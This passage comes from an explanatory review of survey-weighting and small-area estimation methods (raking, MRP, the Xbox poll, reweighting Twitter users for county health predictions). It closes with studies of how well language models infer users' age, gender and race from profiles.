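Raking also helps when researchers have the full population table but some of the table's cells contain nobody from the sample. Post-stratification can't assign a weight to an empty cell. As *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes, raking avoids this problem because it matches only the totals.

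### The price of large weights

Weighting can make an estimate depend heavily on a few people. In County C, few older residents use the platform, so a sample of 180 users would include 160 young people and only 20 older ones. Each young user gets a weight of 0.45 and each older user a weight of 5.4. The 20 older users then account for 60% of the total weight, and if one of them falls ill, the county's estimated rate of poor health rises by 3 percentage points.

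The statistician Leslie Kish devised a standard measure of this cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

By Kish's formula, County C's 180 users have an effective sample size of about 53, meaning that their weighted data are roughly as precise as data from 53 equally weighted users. County A's weights are less extreme, and its 1,800 users have an effective sample size of about 1,360. Kish's formula counts only the noise that weighting adds. Meng's version also includes the error from who is in the sample, so a survey's effective sample size can be large by Kish's formula but tiny by Meng's.

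In County C, the weights remove more error than they add. Without them, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) would be about 10 points, nearly all of it from the skew in age. With them, it is 6.2 points, all from chance. But if health there hardly depended on age, with 20% of the young and 24% of older people in poor health, there would be little skew to remove, and the same weights would increase the typical error from 3.6 points to 5.9.

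Survey organisations therefore often trim their weights, which means capping the largest ones. A cap of 3 in the original County C would reduce the older users' share of the estimate from 60% to 45%. The estimate would then be about 3 points too low on average, but it would vary less from sample to sample, and the typical error would fall from 6.2 points to 5.6. With more users, chance would matter less and the cap would increase the typical error.

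The other common remedy is to merge small groups. When Giordano and colleagues raked three surveys, they followed a guideline that each category should contain at least 5% of the respondents. They merged the American states into four regions, for example. This keeps the weights stable but leaves differences between states in the same region uncorrected. A researcher studying counties can't merge places so freely, because the study is about the differences between them.

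### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) deals with small groups by estimating their outcomes with a model. A researcher who wanted to estimate poor health in every county would first fit an equation such as

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α + age effect + education effect + county effect

to everyone in the sample. Here p is a person's chance of being in poor health, and α sets the general level. The county effect allows people of the same age and education to differ from one county to another. A fuller model could include facts about each county, such as its unemployment rate.

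What makes the regression "multilevel" is how it treats these effects. It assumes that the county effects, for instance, vary around an average, and it estimates from the data how widely they vary. It then pulls each county's estimate toward the overall pattern, with a stronger pull where the county has fewer people in the sample. In a simplified version with one group and no logarithms,

estimate = overall rate + [n ÷ (n + k)] × (county's own rate − overall rate)

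where n is the number of people from the county and k is the variance among people within a county divided by the variance among the counties' true rates. Suppose 30% of older people nationally are in poor health, and the true county rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then k is 84. If a county has 10 older users and half of them are in poor health, its estimate is only 32%, because 5 sick people out of 10 could easily be chance. If it has 1,000 older users and half are in poor health, the estimate is 48%.

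The researcher then predicts the outcome for every group in every county, including groups with no users in the sample. If a county's sample has no older graduates, for example, the model can combine its estimates for older people, graduates and that county. The last step is ordinary post-stratification, in which the researcher averages the predictions for each county, weighting each group by its census count there.

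This makes estimates for small places much steadier, but it also makes unusual places look ordinary. If half of the older people in the county with 10 users were in poor health, the model would miss most of the problem. MRP also needs the same within-group assumption as weighting. If older users everywhere are healthier than other older residents, the model applies the users' rate of poor health to all older residents.

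Giordano and colleagues compared MRP with raking on a survey that recruited respondents through Twitter. Of 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their surname. Adjusting for age, education, decade of marriage and place lowered the estimate for the United States to 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. Some of the raking weights were above 30, and raking's standard error was about 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for MRP. The rough agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because both estimates would be too high if women who had kept their names were more eager to answer a survey about it.

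The methods can also disagree widely. The same researchers used national polls from 2004 to estimate support for same-sex marriage in California. The raw figure was 33%, raking gave 35% and MRP gave 46%. Raking reweighted respondents from the whole country to match Californians' demographics, but did not account for where they lived. The MRP model included each respondent's state, along with the state's religious makeup and presidential vote, so it could account for Californians being more liberal than similar people elsewhere. The MRP estimate had a standard error nearly three times as large. The difference matters for predictions about counties because people of the same age, race and education can hold quite different views in different places.

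MRP also works on data that don't come from surveys. In *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, Ferres and Gauvin (2026) applied it to call records from one phone company in Santiago, Chile. The richest of five income groups made up 31% of the population but only 14% of the users. They used income group, gender and municipality to model how far people ranged from the centre of their usual movements, then averaged the predictions, weighting each group by its census count. This lowered the estimated average distance from 24.2 km to 20.2 km.

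A shortage of rich users can't explain that fall, because the richest group travelled furthest in the raw data and giving it more weight would have raised the average. The model's estimates were lower than the raw averages in every income group. This may be partly because of where in the city the company's customers lived, and partly because the model used the logarithm of distance. Averaging logarithms and converting back gives a lower figure than an ordinary average when a few people travel very far. An adjusted estimate can therefore differ from the raw one for reasons that have little to do with who was in the sample.

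### The Xbox election poll

The best-known success of MRP is *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), which used a poll that ran on the Xbox gaming platform for the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men were 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, who lost the election.

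Wang and colleagues divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This produced 176,256 groups, about one for every two respondents, so simple averages within groups would have been useless. They instead fitted a multilevel model and weighted its predictions by each group's size in 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. The average error for individual states was 2.5 points, which is good for such a sample but too large to call a close state.

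The estimates were also accurate for people who rarely play on an Xbox. The model put Obama's support among women aged 65 and over at 49.5%, close to the 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. The sample had too few older women to produce this estimate from their answers alone, so the model also used answers from the many older men, younger women, and Democrats and Republicans of every kind in the sample.

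Much of this success probably depended on party, ideology and past vote. A self-described Democrat who voted for Obama in 2008 was likely to vote for him again whether or not he owned an Xbox, so respondents could not differ much from other voters in the same group. Few traits predict a person's health or life satisfaction that well. The census also doesn't record party. Wang and colleagues could use it only because exit polls had recorded it, and no comparable source covers every county.

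Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also used party affiliation to track changes in opinion. After adjusting the Xbox answers for party, they found that most of the apparent swings during the campaign came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, rather than from people changing their minds. The poll had recorded each person's party the first time they took part, so the researchers could see when fewer Democrats answered. On Twitter, the same drop could look like a real loss of support.

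A single election is limited evidence. The paper also appeared after the result, so its accuracy is less impressive than that of a forecast published in advance. But the authors used exit poll data only from 2008, so they could in principle have made the same estimates during the campaign.

### What can researchers claim after a correction?

Statisticians call samples of platform users or Xbox players nonprobability samples because nobody knows how likely each person was to be included. In a probability sample, the researchers set those chances themselves. If they give one person a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and another a 1 in 500 chance, they can weight the first twice as heavily without knowing anything else about either of them. Beaumont (2025), in *Handling non-probability sample data*, writes that statistical agencies adopted probability samples partly because their validity does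 not depend on a model being right.

In practice the difference is smaller, since most people now refuse to take part. Wang and colleagues cite response rates for US telephone polls that fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. At that rate, a pollster also has to assume that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. But random selection still prevents people from volunteering because they care about the subject, and it reaches people who would never have found the survey.

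With a nonprobability sample, researchers have to estimate each person's chance of being included or model the outcome. To estimate these chances, they can compare the volunteers with a smaller random sample to see which traits distinguish the two groups. They then give smaller weights to people with traits that are overrepresented among the volunteers. Other methods, such as MRP, model the outcome. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* (Wu, 2022) reviews both approaches, along with "doubly robust" methods that combine them and need only one of the two models to be correct.

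Using two models does not help if both omit the trait that matters. In a comment on the review, Bailey (2022) points out that Wu's tools all rely on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded traits, taking part is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails when poor health itself stops people from posting, which is why adjusting for age barely helped in the earlier example.

The main US association of pollsters was cautious about these methods for similar reasons. Its *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) concluded that nonprobability samples had often done well in election polls but that the evidence was "less clear in other domains". Elections are unusual because polls can be checked against an official result and past votes strongly predict new ones.

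In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) tested the corrections on a problem closer to county health. They treated 1.5 million census survey records from California as a complete population and tried to estimate, for each of 281 areas, the share of people with public health insurance for the poor. They repeatedly drew a random sample of about 7,300 people and a sample of about 74,000 "volunteers", in which people with lower incomes were more likely to be included. The correction methods could use age, race and sex but not income.

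The researchers set the volunteers' bias at three levels, based on errors others had measured in real online surveys. The table shows the typical error for an area, in percentage points, calculated from the study's mean squared errors.

| Method | Low bias (3 points) | Average bias (6 points) | Extreme bias (19 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample with a multilevel model | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
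| Volunteers, weighted | 4.1 | 6.1 | 18.3 |
| Volunteers, MRP | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Both samples, using the outcome to set the weights | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

At the average level of bias, MRP on 74,000 volunteers was barely more accurate than a similar model on a random sample a tenth of the size. At the extreme level, weighting and MRP removed almost none of the error, because it came from income and neither method used income data. Researchers would usually have some measure of income, so the test is harsh in that respect. But some unrecorded trait nearly always affects who takes part.

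The last method in the table did best because the random sample had also measured who had public insurance. Researchers could compare the rates of public insurance in the two samples and weight for the difference without knowing its cause. This is possible only when a trustworthy survey already asks about the outcome, and Kawano and colleagues note that people often turn to volunteers because no such survey exists.

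The stated uncertainty was less reliable than the estimates. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but MRP's intervals did so 77% of the time with low bias, 32% with average bias, and almost never with extreme bias. This is Meng's Big Data Paradox again. With 74,000 people the intervals are narrow, but they don't account for bias. Researchers can't tell from the volunteers' data alone which column of the table applies.

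## Does reweighting Twitter users improve county predictions?

Researchers who predict county statistics can check whether weighting helped by comparing weighted and unweighted predictions with the official figures, which pollsters often can't do. The few tests so far have had mixed results. Standard weighting of Twitter users by age or income made predictions worse. A modified method improved predictions of one outcome a good deal and of three others slightly, but it isn't clear that the improvement came from removing selection bias.

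### A test in the 100 largest counties

In *Reducing Sampling Bias in Social Media Data for County Health Inference* (2014), Culotta predicted 27 statistics, including obesity, teen births and access to healthy food, for the 100 most populous US counties. The data were 4.31 million tweets with coordinates, from 1.46 million users. Culotta sorted words into 80 psychological categories and calculated the share of each county's users who used each category in their tweets or profile descriptions. A ridge regression then related those shares to the official statistics.

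To weight the users, Culotta had to infer their gender and race. First names indicated a gender for 48% of them. For race, Culotta labelled several hundred profiles by hand and trained a classifier on their one-sentence descriptions. It assigned a race to 32% of users, and in tests about 70% of its assignments were correct.

The weights reduced the prediction error by 4.3% on average and improved 20 of the 27 statistics. If weighting made no difference and each result were a coin flip, 20 or more improvements would happen about 1% of the time. But many of the statistics rise and fall together. Counties with high child poverty also tend to have more teen births and more people without insurance, so the 27 results amount to far fewer independent tests. (The same count appears in an earlier paper with a different meaning. There, Culotta (2014), in *Estimating County Health Statistics with Twitter*,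 improved 20 of 27 predictions by adding unweighted tweets to demographic data.)

Culotta's reweighting only partly corrected the sample. It used calculated weights only for women and for Black and Hispanic users. In Culotta's example, women are 60% of a county's residents but 30% of its Twitter users, so each woman counts twice. If men keep a weight of 1, this raises women's share to only 46%. The reweighting also did not adjust for a user's gender or race when that trait was unknown.

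The gender estimates were also doubtful. Women's estimated share of a county's users was unrelated to their share of its residents (r = .02). This mismatch could reflect real differences in who tweets from each county, which weighting should correct, or errors in inferring gender from names, which weighting would compound. The same correlation was .56 for the combined share of Black and Hispanic people.

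In one respect the test was stricter than most, because Culotta never trained and tested a model on counties from the same state. Using a random split instead raised one version's average correlation from .25 to .29, which gives some idea of how much a model can gain from recognising a region.

Weighting is easier in large urban counties. These averaged 14,500 users in Culotta's study, and the smallest sample, from Honolulu, had 845. Culotta divided users into only a few groups, so each group usually had hundreds of members and no single person could have much influence. With so many users, chance also contributes little to the error, so weighting can remove a larger share of it. In a rural county with 100 users, one person can have much more influence, and chance contributes more to the error.

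### Estimating age, gender, income and education from tweets

Giorgi and colleagues tested weighting on smaller counties too, using the 2,041 counties and 6.06 million users of the County Tweet Lexical Bank. They predicted death rates from heart disease and suicide, average life satisfaction, and the share of adults who described their health as fair or poor. Their method multiplies each user's word frequencies by a correction weight before averaging:

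county score for a word = sum of (user's weight × user's relative frequency) ÷ number of users

The later steps, from topics to ridge regression, are the same with or without weights.

Twitter profiles don't record age, gender, income or education in any usable form, so the team estimated all four from each user's tweets, a method called demographic inference. The age and gender models came from earlier research on people who had stated their age and gender on Facebook, Twitter or blogs. The income model came from data on 2,623 survey participants who reported their income and shared their posts. The team trained the education model on the Facebook posts of 4,062 people.

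The table compares the resulting estimates with the census and with Pew's national surveys of Twitter users. The census and Twitter columns are averages over counties.

| Trait | Accuracy of the model | Census | Users, estimated from tweets | Twitter users, from Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | r = .86 | 39.3 | 22.1 | 28.8 |
| Female | 90% correct | 50.4% | 53.8% | 48.3% |
| Median income | r = .41 | $48,280 | $36,437 | $58,660 |
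| Bachelor's degree | 62% correct (three levels) | 22.3% | 40.5% | 42.9% |

A correlation of .41 means the model accounts for only about 17% of the variation in people's incomes. Errors that large might not matter if they averaged out over thousands of users, but many of these counties have only a few hundred.

### Why ordinary weights made the predictions worse

Giorgi and colleagues first tried standard post-stratification with one trait at a time. The table shows the correlation between predicted and official figures.

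| Outcome | No weights | Weighted by age | By gender | By income | By education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | .751 | .622 | .755 | .703 | .762 |
| Suicide | .614 | .492 | .619 | .530 | .617 |
| Life satisfaction | .445 | .239 | .437 | .455 | .457 |
| Fair or poor health | .748 | .595 | .744 | .716 | .754 |
| Average of the four | .640 | .487 | .641 | .599 | .648 |

Weighting by age hurt predictions the most, even though age is the best-known difference between Twitter users and everyone else and the age model was quite accurate. Weighting by education helped slightly. All three combinations of traits tested reduced the average correlation, to between .473 and .627, whether the weights came from raking or from a shortcut that treats the traits as unrelated.

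They identify two causes. One is that the models squeeze their estimates toward the average. A regression that is unsure about someone makes a cautious guess, so few people get very high or very low estimates. For a well-calibrated model,

spread of the estimates = r × spread of the true values

where spread means the standard deviation. Suppose users' true incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000. At r = .41, the estimates have a standard deviation of only $16,400. If they follow a bell curve around $36,000, about 1 user in 20,000 will have an estimated income above $100,000, although many more really earn that much.

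The other cause is that some groups have almost no users. Squeezed estimates make this worse by emptying the highest and lowest groups. The team divided age into 11 bands and income into 10. Suppose 20% of a county's adults are over 65, but the model places only two of its 1,000 Twitter users in that band. Each of the two gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.002 = 100, and together they supply a fifth of the county's word scores. If one of them is a fishing shop, its posts supply a tenth of the county's word scores and are counted as those of older residents. Gender and education have only two groups each, which may be why weighting by them did little harm.

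The age weights may also have used the wrong target. Three of the four outcomes are age-adjusted. Weighting users to match their own county's age mix gives older users' language more weight in a retirement county, but the age adjustment has already removed most of the effect of the county's older population from its official rate. In *Supplementary Materials for Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2022), a county's median age has almost no correlation with heart-disease deaths (.03), fair or poor health (.02) or life satisfaction (−.05), but it does correlate with suicide (.30). Weighting every county to one standard age mix would have suited the age-adjusted outcomes better.

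### Three repairs

The team's first repair, estimator redistribution, stretches the squeezed estimates until they match Pew's national figures for Twitter users. By the team's calculation from those figures, 51.1% of users were aged 18 to 29. The researchers find the youngest 51.1% of users in their sample, according to the model, and spread their estimated ages over that range:

new age = 18 + (old age − lowest old age) × (29 − 18) ÷ (highest old age − lowest old age)

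If the youngest 51.1% of users have estimated ages from 13 to 22, the method stretches those ages to span 18 to 29. An estimated age of 20 becomes 18 + 7 × 11 ÷ 9, or about 26.6. The next 31.8% of users are spread over ages 30 to 49 in the same way, and so on. Users stay in the same order, so the method can't correct errors in how the model ranked them by age. It also assumes that the sample resembles Twitter's users in general, although the sample contains only people who tweeted often and in English and could be placed in a county.

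The Pew target may be slightly wrong as well. In the revised text of the study, Giorgi and colleagues say they multiplied the share of each group that uses social media by the share that uses Twitter. If both are shares of the population, as they describe them, the multiplication counts the same difference twice. For example, if 90% of young people use social media and 35% use Twitter, while 35% of older people use social media and 7% use Twitter, young people are 5 times as likely to use Twitter. Multiplying the two shares makes them appear about 13 times as likely. In the 2021 preprint, they describe the calculation without this step but report the same results, so the error may be in the revised description rather than the calculation.

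Redistribution raised the average correlation from .487 to .587 with age weights and from .599 to .625 with income weights. Both results were still below the .640 correlation without any weights.

Their second repair, adaptive binning, merges small groups. The researchers set a minimum number of users, find the smallest group in the county and, if it falls short, combine it with the smaller of its neighbours. They repeat this until every group is large enough or only one is left. With a minimum of 50, for example, they might merge a county's 30 users aged 45 to 49 with its 40 users aged 40 to 44.

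Requiring a minimum number of users per group made the biggest difference of any correction. With redistributed incomes and a minimum of 50 users per group, weighting by income raised the average correlation to .674. A minimum of 1,000 gave .642, almost the same as no weighting, because few counties had enough users for more than one group. Weighting by age gave at most .636, whatever the minimum.

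Merging also removes the correction where samples are small. If 40% of a county's 120 users appear to have degrees, the graduate group has 48 people, below the minimum of 50, so the two education groups merge and nobody is weighted by education. A county needs at least 100 users to have two groups of 50, and the dataset's smallest counties have barely more than that. The method therefore does least for the small, mostly rural counties that Culotta's test left out.

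The third repair, informed smoothing, adds imaginary users who match the census. If k is the number of imaginary users,

smoothed share of users = (real users in the group + k × group's share of residents) ÷ (all real users + k)

The correction weight is the group's share of residents divided by this smoothed share. Suppose 20% of a county's residents have high incomes, but only 2 of its 100 users do. Without smoothing, each of those two gets a weight of 10. Adding 10 imaginary users, two of them with high incomes, raises the group's share to 4 ÷ 110 and lowers the weight to 5.5. With 100 imaginary users, the weight is 1.8, and as k grows it approaches 1, which means no correction. In a county with 10,000 users and the same mix, k = 10 lowers the weight only from 10 to 9.9.

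Smoothing works much like trimming large weights, except that it affects small samples most. It helped income and education weights more than age weights. Matching the imaginary users to the census seems to matter, because when Giorgi and colleagues instead added one imaginary user to every group, regardless of its size in the population, they found no improvement over the unweighted model.

Giorgi and colleagues hoped to see average weights differ between counties, since the skew should vary from place to place. Without smoothing, the income weights were about the same size everywhere. With smoothing, they varied most at k = 100, which the team treats as closer to what it wanted. But smoothing shrinks the weights of a county with 100 users far more than those of a county with 100,000, so at least some of that variation must reflect the size of the samples rather than how skewed they are.

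### How much did accuracy improve?

The final method combines all three repairs with raking. It uses a minimum of 50 users per group and 10 imaginary users. The table shows the best version for each outcome.

| Outcome | Weighted by | r, before → after | R², before → after | Typical error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease deaths per 100,000 | Income, education | .753 → .769 | .563 → .588 | 30.14 → 29.26 |
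| Suicides per 100,000 | Income | .614 → .626 | .371 → .388 | 3.67 → 3.62 |
| Life satisfaction (1 to 5) | Income | .445 → .542 | .187 → .286 | .024 → .022 |
| Adults in fair or poor health (%) | Income, education | .746 → .778 | .552 → .603 | 3.82 → 3.60 |

In the abstract of the version published at the ICWSM conference in 2022, Giorgi and colleagues report a 53.0% increase in R² for life satisfaction and a 17.8% average increase across the four outcomes. Both numbers also appear in the preprint, and the accuracy tables in the revised text are the same.

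The 17.8% is an average of four percentage increases: about 4.4% for heart disease, 4.6% for suicide, 52.9% for life satisfaction and 9.2% for fair or poor health. Without life satisfaction, the average is 6.1%. The increase for life satisfaction is so large partly because its R² started low, which makes the same absolute gain a larger percentage. Using one version for all four outcomes, weighting by income alone, raises average R² from .418 to .464, an increase of 11%.

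Reweighting reduces the typical error in predicted heart disease deaths by less than 1 per 100,000, from about 30 to about 29, which a health department would hardly notice. Predictions of life satisfaction improve much more relative to the model's performance before reweighting, but most of the variation between counties remains unexplained.

### Were income weights pointing the right way?

Reweighting users by income improved the predictions more than reweighting by any other trait, even though the model that estimated their incomes was weak. Its raw estimates put the median user's income about $12,000 below the census median, while Pew's figures put it about $10,000 above. Weights based on the raw estimates would therefore favour users who seem rich, but if Pew is right, they should favour users who seem poor.

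On education, however, the model's estimates match Pew's figures, with Twitter users about twice as likely as residents of the average county to have a degree. MOSAIC (2021), a project at Georgetown University, likewise found that Twitter users were much less likely than other people in their states to have ended their education at high school. Pew's income figures suggest that Twitter users did not have low incomes, although a group with that many graduates could if most of them were young.

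Some of the conflict may come from different definitions of income. Giorgi and colleagues do not say whether the people whose posts trained the model reported their own annual income or their household's, or which of the two the census figures measure. A typical person earns less than a typical household, so comparing personal incomes with household incomes would make even a representative sample look poor.

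Redistribution probably reverses the direction of the weights. Once the estimates match Pew's national figures, the typical user is richer than the typical resident, so the final method should on average give more weight to users who seem poor. This agrees better with the survey evidence and may be one reason income weights began to help. But the redistribution is national, so whether one county's users are richer or poorer than their neighbours still depends on which users the model ranks as rich. The team's chart of the income weights shows how far they are from 1 but not whether they are above or below it, so their direction remains uncertain.

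### Choosing the settings on the same counties

Giorgi and colleagues chose the traits, the minimum group size and the amount of smoothing by searching for the combination that predicted the four outcomes most accurately across all the counties. They then reported that accuracy as the result, and they mention no separate set of counties for a final test. Although the ridge regression never used a county's own official figure to predict that county, the choice of settings depended on the official figures for every county.

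Picking the best result from many attempts makes that result look better than it is. For adaptive binning alone, the study reports 50 combinations of traits, methods and minimum sizes, 20 of which beat the unweighted average of .640. Small differences also arise by chance. The unweighted correlation for heart disease is .751 in one part of the study and .753 in another, probably because one step in the analysis uses random numbers.

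The choice of settings is unlikely to explain the result for life satisfaction, where the correlation rose by almost .10. The gains from income weights were also similar across settings, with average correlations of .666, .674 and .663 for minimum sizes of 10, 50 and 100. The choice of settings could account for more of the gain for suicide, where the correlation rose by only .012.

The choice of traits is a bigger worry for anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere. All 20 successful combinations included income or education, but someone choosing in advance would probably have started with age. A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing the traits and settings on some counties and then testing once on the rest. Even then, the best traits for heart disease may not be the best for another outcome or platform.

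### Does higher accuracy mean that the bias is gone?

Weights can improve a prediction without making the sample more representative, because they add census data to the model. With ordinary post-stratification, and at least one user in every group, the weighted formula simplifies to

county score for a word = sum over groups of (group's share of residents × average frequency of the word among the group's users)

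The first part comes entirely from the census. If rich people wrote the same way in every county, and poor people did too, the scores would depend only on the census figures, not on the local tweets.

Suppose the users in counties E and F tweet identically. In each county, half of the users appear to have low incomes and write "vacation" once in 10,000 words, while the other half appear to have high incomes and write it three times. Without weights, both counties score 2. If 70% of E's residents have low incomes and 30% of F's do, weighting the users to match gives scores of 1.6 for E and 2.4 for F. A model that links "vacation" to good health will then predict better health in F. That prediction may well be right, since richer counties are usually healthier, but the model could have made it from the census figures alone.

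The two groups are bound to differ in their language because the researchers used that language to divide them. If the income model actually measured how formally people write, the weights would still make the language of rich counties look more formal. The county predictions could therefore become more accurate even if its income estimates for users were wrong.

Income is closely related to these outcomes. According to Giorgi and colleagues, a county's income correlates at −.58 with heart-disease deaths, −.65 with fair or poor health, −.31 with suicide and .37 with life satisfaction. A rough calculation shows how much the unweighted model might have gained from income as one extra variable. If a is the correlation between the tweet-based predictions and the outcome, b is the correlation between income and the outcome, and c is the correlation between the predictions and income (all without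 their signs), then the best linear combination of predictions and income has

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) ÷ (1 − c²)

The study doesn't report how strongly the predictions correlate with income (c). If c is .6 for heart disease, adding income would raise the correlation from .753 to .77, about what the weights achieved. Adding income would also roughly match the weights for fair or poor health if c is .65, and for suicide if c is .3. These values are plausible, but adding income would help less if c were higher.

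For life satisfaction, by contrast, adding income raises the correlation from .445 to only .48 if c is .5, well short of the .542 reached with weights. Adding income would reach .542 only if the tweet-based predictions were almost unrelated to income (c of about .15), which is hard to believe when tweets predict a county's income so well. So the weights probably did more than add information about a county's typical income. They might have removed some selection bias, used details of the income distribution that a single income figure leaves out, or both.

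The same question arises about race in Culotta's results. Some of the largest improvements were for health insurance, single-parent households and low birth weight, all of which vary with a county's racial makeup. Weighting Black and Hispanic users by their share of the population would give the model some information about that makeup. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding the census figures to both the weighted and unweighted models and checking whether the weights still help.

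Giorgi and colleagues also measured representativeness more directly. After the correction, the sample's estimated age, income and education were closer to the census figures, while gender was slightly further away. But they measured this change with the same estimates they used for the weights. Some of the improvement also came from revising the estimates, not from reweighting. For instance, the age gap shrank even though the final method doesn't weight by age, and the team suggest that redistribution explains this. To check whether the sample became more representative, researchers would need to know users' true ages and incomes, perhaps from a survey.

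There is better evidence that the mismatch between users and residents matters. Giorgi and colleagues cite work by Weeg and others, who compared how often people mentioned 22 diseases on Twitter with how common the diseases were. Accuracy nearly doubled when they used disease rates among Twitter users instead of rates for the whole population. This matched the target to the sample, so they did not have to guess anyone's income. But the result describes Twitter users, and a health department needs to know about everyone.

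Mangalik and colleagues later used the repaired weights for their weekly scores of depression and anxiety. Jaidka and colleagues had already weighted by the same four traits and found that their correlations changed little. Iacus and Porro list no demographic weights among their safeguards, which is reasonable because their study describes only people who tweet. The evidence that weighting improves predictions about all residents still comes mainly from four outcomes in one dataset that ends in 2015.

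## Can multilevel models and language models do better than reweighting?

Giorgi and colleagues calculated their weights separately for each county, but many counties had too few users for that to work well. Two other approaches combine data from different places. One is to model who joins the platform. If a woman in her thirties has a 1 in 20 chance of using it, each user in that group counts for 20 residents. The other is to model how the outcome varies by group, as multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) does.

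Reweighting needs only users' traits and official headcounts, while MRP also needs each user's own outcome, such as whether that person is in poor health or plans to vote Republican. Tweets rarely reveal this, which is one reason county studies relate word frequencies to official death rates instead. Language models may get around this problem because they can guess both a person's traits and opinions from a profile.

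### Estimating each group's chance of being on Twitter

In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) modelled who joins a platform. (They are not the team behind the Xbox poll.) They first built M3, a classifier that works in 32 languages and estimates a user's age group and gender, and whether the account belongs to an organisation. To train it, they collected millions of profiles whose owners had revealed their age or gender in phrases such as "26 y/o dude", then hid those phrases so that the classifier had to rely on other clues.

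M3 uses only the account's two names, short biography and picture. Leaving out the tweets helps because many users appear only once in a random sample of tweets, which gives little text to work with. It also keeps the demographic labels separate from the language that a health model will analyse later, a separation that Giorgi and colleagues could not make.

The second step is a regression based on the formula

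residents of a region = sum over groups of (users in the group ÷ the group's chance of being on Twitter)

Suppose County A has 100,000 adults, and 12,000 young adults and 6,000 older adults there use the platform. If 30% of young adults and 10% of older adults join, the formula gives 12,000 ÷ 0.3 + 6,000 ÷ 0.1 = 100,000. In practice nobody knows these percentages, so the regression estimates them by finding the multipliers, here 3.33 and 10, that best convert users into residents across many regions with known populations.

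Wang and colleagues tested this on 3.2 million Twitter users in the regions of 30 European countries. They left out one region at a time and predicted its population from the others.

| Information used | Average error in the predicted population |
|---|---|
| Number of users only | 88% |
| Users by age, or by gender | about 60% |
| Users by age and gender together | 54% |
| The same, plus census tables of residents by age and gender | 33% |
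| The same, but with the whole country left out | 81% |

The improvement from 88% to 54% is good evidence that the inferred traits carry useful information, even though M3 often gets ages wrong. The drop to 33% is harder to interpret because that model also used logarithms, which suit an error measured in percentages, and the team warn that they can't separate the two effects. The model also let a group's chance of being on Twitter vary between the regions of a country.

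If only 2.5% of County C's older residents use the platform, the multipliers from places like County A give an estimate of 12,000 ÷ 0.3 + 1,500 ÷ 0.1 = 55,000 residents, but the county has 100,000. The 81% error for countries left out of the training data is the same problem on a larger scale.

An error of 33% is still large, and governments already count their residents. The estimated chances are more useful than the population estimates, because researchers could turn these chances into weights for other questions. Wang and colleagues did not test whether such weights improve estimates of health or opinion. A test on headcounts can't show whether they do, because the estimated population of County A would be correct even if its older users were much healthier than the older people who stay offline.

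### How well can language models guess a user's traits?

M3 predicts age much less accurately than gender. On a scale where 1 means that every label is correct for every group, it scored 0.92 for gender across the 32 languages but only 0.43 for age, where random guessing would score 0.21. People find age hard to judge too, and the human annotators agreed much less often about age than about gender. M3's accuracy on age also varied widely by language, from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh. In a test of gender predictions on portrait photographs, it labelled 14% of darker-skinned women as men, compared with 1% of lighter-skinned women.

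Large language models need no special training for this task. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with increasing amounts of information about 263 American users of X. The researchers had to switch to the older GPT-4o when they added photographs. The table shows the percentage of users each setup labelled correctly, with age divided into six groups.

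| Information given | Age | Gender | Race or ethnicity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35 | 94 | 69 | 23 |
| Names, biography and three posts | 52 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| The same, plus profile photo | 58 | 98 | 85 | 49 |

Most of the wrong age guesses were only one group off. With photographs, 90% of guesses were in the right group or one next to it. When both models used the same profiles and only three age groups, GPT-5 got 66% right and M3 got 51%. From names alone, GPT-5 often confused Hispanic users with white users, and Asian users with those in the "other" category. The researchers suggest that many people from these groups use English or culturally neutral names online.

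These figures are probably too high for ordinary users. Yang and colleagues looked for people who had posted about their own birthdays and dropped anyone whose age, gender or race was unclear. They also determined most users' race from their selfies, so adding the photo gave the model the same evidence the human labellers had used.

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) used a better check, comparing the models' guesses with what 1,384 users had said about themselves in a 2018 survey. The researchers gave two OpenAI models only each person's username and let them search the web. GPT-4o got the gender right for 78% of users and o3 for 79%, well below the 94% or more in the test on selected profiles.

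The other results look better than they are. GPT-4o put 72% of users in the right age group and o3 put 90%, but one of the four groups ran from 25 to 64. Since the median age in the original survey was 33, answering "25 to 64" every time would probably have scored well. The social class result has a similar problem because the researchers merged the three middle classes into one, after which GPT-4o scored 88%. For political orientation, which had three options, GPT-4o scored 59% and o3 42%.

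o3's accuracy on social class also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 18% to 65%. GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising conservatives than liberals or moderates. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better, but no model can reliably infer a person's income from a profile that contains no clue about it.

### What do misclassified ages do to the weights?

Giorgi and colleagues found that age estimates that fall too close to the average leave the oldest and youngest groups empty. Weights can also be wrong even when the groups are the right size.

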